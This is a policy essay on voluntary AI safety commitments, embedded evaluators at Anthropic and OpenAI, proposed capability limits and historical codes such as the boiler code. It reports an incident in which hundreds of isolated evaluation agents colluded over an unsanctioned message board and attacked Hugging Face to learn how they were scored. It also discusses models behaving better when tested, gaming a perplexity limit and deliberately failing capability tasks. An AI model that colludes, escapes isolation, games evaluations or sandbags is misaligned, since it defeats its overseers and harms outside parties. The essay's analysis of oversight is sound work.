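In November 2026 several governments and AI companies signed a declaration called the Paris Call. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, as signatories. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the official French publication, cites the Seoul commitments among the efforts that laid the groundwork for the declaration.

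The developers' most concrete promise is to have a way of shutting down any model under their control, even during training or internal use. An inspector could test this by asking a developer to stop a model and timing how long it took. The promise about outside testing is much looser. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so a company that allows hardly any outside testing could keep this promise without changing anything.

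The declaration is also cautious about incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. The signatories recognize the value of sharing timely information about serious incidents, but they agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help." They do promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, which could become important in countries that have such standards.

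Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration is too weak. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The White House study had recommended that future commitments be specific, suited to each kind of company and open to public verification. The Paris Call does separate the duties of developers from those of governments, and its signatories agree to publish their non-sensitive test results in a standard format. Researchers could check in a year whether those results exist, but they would find it much harder to judge whether a company had allowed outside testing wherever it was "appropriate."

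### What outsiders learned from the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation, not to steal the answers.

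These details matter for preventing another attack. If a single agent had found a hole in the evaluation's defenses, OpenAI could have just closed it. Because hundreds of supposedly isolated agents cooperated, OpenAI also has to find out how they communicated and why nobody stopped them. An outside investigator needs detailed records of what the agents did and wrote to establish this, and the developer holds many of those records. The inquiry is therefore good evidence that outsiders can explain a failure if they get access, but it provides no evidence that they would have prevented this one, since METR published its findings after the agents had attacked another company.

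Developers had usually brought in outside testers at a later stage. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model's final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company's own staff may use a model for months before customers do. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every agent, which a test of the model alone can't reveal. Some models can also recognize that they are being tested and may behave better as a result.

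Apollo Research, a nonprofit when it began its work on deceptive AI, sells such evaluations and would benefit if developers accepted this argument. But outside testers have found problems by examining a company's procedures. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

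In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on September 12. Competition had weakened the companies' earlier promises, but this time Anthropic's promise seems to have prompted OpenAI to match it. Public alarm probably helped too. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that Altman's pledge came after details of the Hugging Face attack had shaken the field.

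Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving this access to six METR employees. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic is also in early discussions with Hugging Face about becoming an evaluator.

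OpenAI announced four assessors in November. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will mainly advise OpenAI's own researchers. The other two, Apollo Research and the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, published detailed terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively.

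| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, records and approved employees | A handful of models and selected safety tests |
| What the company can keep out of reports | Some confidential information | Confidential information, and statements by employees that nobody has confirmed | Confidential information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
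| What the assessor can tell readers about the limits | Whether redactions significantly affected its findings | How redactions and refusals to confirm statements affected its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

The right to describe an inspection's limits prevents a company from presenting a restricted inspection as a complete one. Transluce will also give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it accepts no payment for the pilot. But it can't publish what it finds in models that only OpenAI uses, where Apollo expects some of the most serious risks to arise.

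OpenAI's program is narrower than Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo's team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, but the details are not yet settled.

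OpenAI said the program met its commitments under a different agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, accepts that this is plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. A company that has made several overlapping promises can ask the public to judge it by the easiest one. Mowshowitz still welcomes the program because he considers the partners credible and the investigations valuable.

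### How much the assessors can publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early test of the arrangement at Anthropic. METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

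Readers therefore know how incomplete the report is, but they have to put a good deal of trust in METR's reading of the redacted evidence, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. The redactions may well be justified, since a public account of how to speed up AI research could make the race more dangerous. The report still drew attention to the subject and, according to NPR, led to calls for new regulation.

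People disagree about whether METR is independent enough to deserve this trust. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. METR had itself disclosed these ties and the fact that it worked in a research center that also hosted some AI company staff. People with the expertise to judge advanced models often come from the same small community, so requiring complete separation could exclude some of the best evaluators.

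Amodei and Anthropic have compared the evaluators with the government examiners who work inside banks. Those examiners keep their access even if the bank dislikes their findings. METR has no such protection, although Anthropic would attract unwelcome attention if it ended the team's access after a critical report.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use. But delaying a report of dangerous behavior in a new model could mean that hospitals start using the model before they hear about the problem.

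The best evidence that assessors improve safety would be a record of the faults they find and what the company does about each. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on development decisions. A company could publish how many recommendations it received and how many it carried out without revealing technical details.

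### The proposal to limit how capable models become

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on common limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, a plan The Next Web described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Under the Seoul commitments, by contrast, each company sets its own limits.

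Common limits need a common measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each piece of text that actually comes next. If the probabilities for n pieces are p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose the passage has four pieces, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. A better model that gave each piece a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. A limit on capability would therefore be a perplexity that companies agreed not to go below.

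A single number such as perplexity is appealing because rival companies could compare it easily, whereas they might argue for months about whether a model had become "too capable." But they would need to agree on the test passages and on a common unit, such as the character, because perplexity per piece of text depends on how a model divides the text. Suppose two models each gave a passage an overall probability of 1/256, but one divided it into four pieces and the other into eight. The first model's perplexity would be the fourth root of 256, or 4, and the second's would be the eighth root, or 2, even though they predicted the passage equally well.

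Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. For example, reinforcement learning can teach a model to write better programs without making it much better at predicting ordinary text. Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which might make models more capable in ways the limit doesn't cover.

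He also considered the measure easy to game. A developer could, for instance, train a model to assign lower probabilities to the kind of text used in the test while leaving its other abilities intact. This would raise its perplexity, so the model would appear to be within the limit. A set of practical tasks would measure capability more directly, but a developer could also train its model to fail those on purpose. Assessors with access to training records would be more likely to catch either trick than someone who saw only the final number.

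Amodei had called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any agreement on the pace of development. The companies would still have to decide who judges whether a safeguard is adequate and what happens to a company that exceeds a limit without an adequate safeguard. They would also need to avoid the antitrust problem of competitors agreeing to delay their products. OpenAI and Anthropic have at least published figures on the proposed measure, so other researchers can examine the disagreement before anyone adopts a limit.

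## Whether voluntary codes delay legislation or become part of it

The limits on AI capabilities that OpenAI proposed would be voluntary, at least at first. People disagree about what such rules lead to. A code may protect the public until a legislature acts, and it may give the legislature a tested text to copy. It may also persuade legislators that they needn't act, as in the economists' model of firms that offer just enough to end a campaign for a law. The same code can do all of these at different times, so its effect depends more on its history than on its wording.

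### How an engineering society's code became state law

In March 1905 a boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. Massachusetts appointed a board to write boiler rules and published them in 1908, according to *140 Years and Counting*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Ohio, Michigan and other states wrote their own, and manufacturers had to meet the rules of each state where they wanted to sell. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* quotes a man who had seen a boiler with 22 stamps.

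ASME formed a committee in 1911 to write a single boiler code. Its members included professors, a steel producer, two boiler manufacturers and an insurance engineer. Some manufacturers objected to limits on steam pressure, and railroad managers wanted separate inspection rules. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* recounts that John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, protested against "propaganda for state control of boiler design." The society published the code in 1915 but had no power to enforce it.

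California made the ASME boiler code binding two years later. Cook's *A Century as a Jurisdiction* describes how a state commission brought together employers, unions, insurers and boiler makers to draft safety orders, then printed the entire code in them. The code set a safety factor of 5 for new boilers, meaning that a boiler's bursting pressure had to be five times its operating pressure. A new boiler that would burst at 500 pounds per square inch could therefore run at 100. Old boilers didn't meet the code, and scrapping them all was impractical, so California wrote extra rules for them. A boiler more than 20 years old with a type of seam that hid cracks needed a factor of 5.5, so one that would burst at 500 pounds could run at only about 91.

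Insurers did much of the boiler inspection. California didn't reinspect boilers that an insurance company had inspected, but it required the insurer's inspectors to earn a state certificate. In 1920 the largest boiler insurer, Hartford Steam Boiler, reported 393,900 internal inspections. Its inspectors found 23,063 dangerous defects and judged 1,139 boilers uninsurable.

Cook reports that California's leading boiler maker built more boilers in the three years after the national code's adoption than in the previous ten, and built them 30% more cheaply. Western manufacturers had feared that the code would let eastern companies take over their market. Chief inspectors from several states and cities founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors in 1919, and one of them called it the code's "enforcement body." By the early 2000s, according to ASME, 49 states and every Canadian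 province had put parts of the code into law.

### Whether the boiler code prevented explosions

Deaths from boilers fell greatly during the twentieth century. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* gives figures for 1880 from Hartford's records, Cook gives ranges for the early 1900s, and ACHR News' *Boiler Injuries Increased in 2001* (2002) reports the National Board's later count.

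| Year | Explosions | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 170 | 259 | 555 |
| Typical year in the early 1900s | 300–400 | 400–500 | 700–800 |
| 2001 | No comparable count | 12 | About 85 |

The National Board recorded 2,219 "incidents" in 2001, but that category includes minor failures and other pressure vessels. Deaths are easier to compare, and they fell by about 97%.

The code doesn't account for all of this. Manufacturers introduced welded drums, X-ray inspection of welds and reliable flame controls in the 1930s, and factories replaced many steam engines with electric motors. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a study of nineteenth-century steamboats, found that an 1852 federal law sharply reduced explosions at first, but that safety per person-mile had been improving from the beginning, before strict regulation. Federal research on boilers may have helped more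 than federal rules.

Historians could learn more from the order in which states adopted the code. Cook lists rules based on it in Ohio and Pennsylvania from 1916, California from 1917, New Jersey from 1918 and New York from 1920. If explosions declined first in the states that acted first, that would be good evidence for the code. But it would not separate the effect of ASME's text from that of state inspectors, because the states introduced both together.

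A standard can also gain force without a statute that requires it. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which insurers originally funded, tests electrical products against its own standards. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) explains that US law never required compliance with UL standards as such, but retailers and insurers came to expect the UL mark, and binding codes and court decisions began to cite the standards. The paper argues that insurers and standards bodies should do the same for AI agents, and warns that they would have to update AI standards much faster.

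### The law that followed the journal editors' rule

Medical journals announced in September 2004 that they would refuse to publish unregistered clinical trials. In October, members of Congress introduced a bill to make registration compulsory, and the American drug industry's trade association opened a voluntary database of trial results. Congress passed a registration law in 2007 as part of the FDA Amendments Act.

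The law was stricter than the editors' rule in requiring companies and researchers to post the results of many trials, usually within a year of finishing them, and in allowing fines of up to $10,000 a day. But it exempted the earliest tests of new drugs in people, and it let researchers register up to 21 days after the first patient enrolled, while the editors required registration before enrollment began. The journals kept their own rule, which still applies to trials the law doesn't cover.

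Congress plainly built on the editors' work, since it used the same public register and the same idea of naming a primary outcome in advance. It's less clear whether the voluntary measures sped up or slowed the law. The editors had shown that registration was practical, but the industry's database gave legislators a reason to wait.

Compliance with the law was poor for years. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that, of 4,209 trials due to report results under the law, 41% had done so on time and 64% had done so at all. The government had not yet fined anyone, whereas a journal editor could reject an unregistered trial immediately.

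### Whether Responsible Care members faced fewer inspections

Voluntary programs can also affect how strictly officials enforce existing laws. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) studied whether OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, went easier on chemical companies that belonged to Responsible Care.

A simple count of inspections could mislead, because companies that are inspected often may join in the hope of being inspected less. Members would then have a history of more inspections even if membership reduced them. The researchers used a control function to correct for this. It first models which companies join, then uses the part of that decision the model leaves unexplained to correct the estimate of joining's effect. Like the instrumental variables method, it requires something that affects joining without directly affecting inspections.

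They also separated planned inspections from those prompted by an accident, complaint or other event. Planned inspections are the better measure of leniency because a plant's current performance doesn't trigger them. Members had fewer planned inspections than non-members, and those they had may have been less intensive. But members were no less likely to be inspected overall. According to an earlier version of the study (2016), the reduction in planned inspections wasn't enough to outweigh the inspections that other events triggered.

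Suppose that in a year inspectors visit 100 of every 1,000 member plants and 100 of every 1,000 non-member plants, but plan only 45 of the visits to members, compared with 60 of the visits to non-members. Members are inspected as often as non-members, but inspectors less often reach them before something has gone wrong.

Accident studies disagree on whether members were safer. If they were, OSHA sensibly spent its time elsewhere; otherwise, it gave them leniency they hadn't earned. Either way, members benefited under existing law, which gives companies a reason to join a voluntary program even when no new law is in prospect.

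### State safe harbors for firms that follow a framework

Legislators can give a voluntary AI framework legal effect without requiring anyone to follow it. The Texas Legislature did this in *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), which took effect in January 2026. Under the act, the state can't hold a company liable for a violation the company discovers through internal review if it substantially follows a recognized risk framework. The act names the generative AI profile published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It doesn't name ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, but a company could argue that the standard qualifies as another recognized framework.

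The safe harbor gives companies only a weak reason to adopt a framework. A company that finds a violation by testing its system gets the same protection without following any framework. Companies also have 60 days to fix a problem after the attorney general notifies them. Many of the law's prohibitions apply only to people who intend harm. For example, the law forbids using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, but unequal results alone don't prove intent. A vendor whose readmission score accidentally misjudged patients over 80 would probably not need the safe harbor.

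The Texas act's safe harbor would not protect a hospital from a negligence suit by a dead patient's family. It covers only penalties sought by the state, which range from $10,000 to $200,000 for a single violation. The act also turns one piece of voluntary guidance into a legal duty. The Joint Commission and CHAI asked hospitals to tell patients about AI "when appropriate," but Texas requires health care providers to tell them by the date of treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency.

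Colorado has gone in the opposite direction. Its 2024 AI act would have required companies using high-risk systems to run risk management programs, which LawFuel describes as aligned with NIST's framework or ISO 42001. Companies that followed such a framework would have had a defense in court. The act never took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) attributes the revision partly to extensive industry pushback and a lawsuit by xAI. The legislature passed the replacement 57–6 in the House and 34–1 in the Senate, and the governor signed it in May 2026.

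The new law dropped both the risk programs and the defense. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* describes the loss of the defense as less significant than it appears, because the legislature also removed the duty of reasonable care and so left companies with less to defend themselves against. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that businesses will keep using AI frameworks anyway to show that they were careful. Two voluntary frameworks therefore came close to being part of Colorado law but are now purely voluntary again.

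### How California and the European Union used companies' own rules

SB 53, California's 2025 law on the largest AI developers, built on the safety frameworks that several of them had already published, some because they had promised to at the Seoul summit. The legislature acknowledged these frameworks in the law's findings but considered the companies' reporting too inconsistent to protect the public. The law requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

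Developers still decide for themselves how much risk is too much, as they did under the Seoul commitments. But a developer that significantly changes its framework must now publish the new version within 30 days and explain why it made the change. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards weren't needed for this model. Before SB 53 the dispute would have been about OpenAI's reputation, but now it also concerned a possible violation of state law. That legal risk gives developers a reason to write their frameworks more clearly, but also to promise less in them.

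The European Union's code of practice, by contrast, explains how to comply with a law, the AI Act, which sets duties for companies that supply general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Independent experts led the drafting, with developers and hundreds of others taking part, and the European Commission published the code in July 2025. A company can sign the code and use it to demonstrate compliance, or refuse and demonstrate compliance another way. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act.

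Meta's refusal didn't release it from the act's duties, which have applied to new models since August 2025. Under the act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in revenue, the limit would be €300 million. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would be 0.01% of revenue for a company of similar size.

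In California, a developer writes its own framework and the state can punish it for not following it. In Europe, the law sets the goal, and a developer that rejects the code has to persuade the Commission that its own method is as good. ASME's boiler code was closer to the European approach, because states told manufacturers how strong a boiler had to be instead of asking each to choose a safety factor.

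### When breaking a promise becomes illegal

Consumer protection law can make a promise binding without new AI legislation, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies whose claims mislead customers. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) cites the agency's cases against DoNotPay and Air AI as examples. DoNotPay had advertised a "robot lawyer," but the FTC said the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

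Both cases were about what a product could do. A broken safety promise is harder to prosecute unless it is specific. If the vendor of the readmission score told hospitals that it retested the score after every update, the FTC could ask for the test records. If the vendor said only that it was "committed to safety," the FTC would have little to check. A careful lawyer would therefore advise the vendor to use the vaguer sentence, so this kind of enforcement may lead companies to promise less, although it makes existing promises more reliable.

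The FTC has also brought a case against a certifier, TRUSTe, which sold seals to websites that met its privacy standards and said it rechecked them every year. According to the FTC, TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of those checks between 2006 and 2013, and in 2014 it agreed to pay $200,000. An organization that certified AI tools or the hospitals that used them could face a similar case if it claimed inspections it never made.

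This route was still open in December 2026, but it depends on what officials choose to pursue. BBB National Programs says courts and regulators often use voluntary standards such as NIST's framework as reference points, even when a company has not promised to follow them.

### What companies said when they opposed a bill

Showing that a code delayed a law requires evidence that someone used the code as an argument against a particular bill, not just that the code came first and the law came late. Letters and testimony are more useful for this than lobbying records, which rarely settle the question. Federal filings show how much a company spent and which bills it lobbied on, but not whether it supported them or what its lobbyists said.

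After the attacks of September 11, 2001, for example, Senator Jon Corzine introduced the Chemical Security Act, which would have required chemical plants to assess how vulnerable they were to terrorists and reduce the danger. The American Chemistry Council opposed the bill and pointed to a security code it had added to Responsible Care in 2002. A Senate committee approved the bill unanimously that July, but the full Senate never voted on it.

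The council also objected to putting the Environmental Protection Agency in charge and to letting officials second-guess how companies made their chemicals. These were serious objections, and the bill might have failed even without the code. But the code covered only part of the problem. Congress's auditors reported in 2003 that the council's members ran about 7% of the 15,000 facilities that held large amounts of dangerous chemicals, and that nobody knew how well prepared the rest were. The council later supported a federal law, and Congress passed one in 2006, about four years after the committee's vote. Congress let that program expire in July 2023, leaving the voluntary code as one of the remaining protections.

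The closest parallel in AI is a letter that OpenAI sent to Governor Gavin Newsom of California in August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature. Without naming the bill, OpenAI asked the state to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they had signed the EU code of practice or agreed to safety testing with a federal agency. OpenAI said it wanted to avoid duplicate and conflicting state rules, which would burden smaller companies most. Newsom signed SB 53 about seven weeks later without such a general exemption, so if OpenAI meant to replace the bill with voluntary agreements, it failed.

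OpenAI had openly opposed an earlier and stricter California bill, SB 1047, in 2024, arguing mainly that the federal government, not individual states, should deal with the national security risks of advanced AI. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, defended it by citing the voluntary commitments that developers had made to reassure legislators. He said the bill asked large developers only to do what they had already promised, which was to test their models for catastrophic risks. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them.

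Companies also disagree about legislation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, noting that the bill would make compulsory what Anthropic and several competitors were already doing. The company worried that without the law, competition would tempt developers to cut back their safety programs. It also stood to gain, because its rivals would have to bear costs it had already accepted.

In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed that the EU's AI Act leave the most general AI models to self-regulation through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. They argued that strict rules would hold back European developers, and France's Mistral was among the companies that had lobbied for lighter ones. Other negotiators refused, and the final act included binding duties for these models. The proposal delayed the negotiations by a few weeks at most, but it may have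 made the final duties lighter.

### How to tell delay from preparation

In these cases, companies and governments offered voluntary AI codes as substitutes for legislation, but legislators in California and Brussels did not accept them in place of laws. The cases therefore don't support a general claim that such codes have delayed legislation. The chemical security case is better evidence of delay, but the council had other objections that might have been enough to stop the bill.

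A company's response to a bill that copies its own code would reveal more about its sincerity than its general statements about regulation. Suppose a vendor has promised to retest its readmission score after every update, and a legislator proposes to require exactly that. If the vendor supports the bill, or asks only for clearer definitions, its promise was probably sincere. If it objects to the test itself, it may never have intended to keep the promise. If it accepts the test but opposes the fines, it may want to be able to break the promise without penalty, or it may reasonably fear large fines for small mistakes. Researchers would have to read the vendor's proposed amendments to tell which.

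The clauses a company wants to add to a law also matter. Gavoor expects that Congress could later turn self-regulatory standards into federal law and use that law to override conflicting state rules. Boiler makers had also wanted uniform rules to avoid conflicts between states, and they got them without weakening the code. But a company could support a modest federal law mainly to get rid of a stricter state one. Comparing the federal and state laws would show whether the public gained or lost protection.

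Researchers should also interview legislators who are undecided on AI bills, since those are the people a code would have to sway. Many states consider nearly identical AI bills in the same year, so researchers could compare states where an industry group had just announced a code with states where none had. If undecided legislators turned against the bill more often in the states with a new code, and cited that code as the reason, that would be strong evidence of delay. If they copied parts of the code into the bill instead, the code would have helped prepare the law. The interviews would need to start before the votes, because legislators asked three years later may recall a more defensible reason than their actual one.
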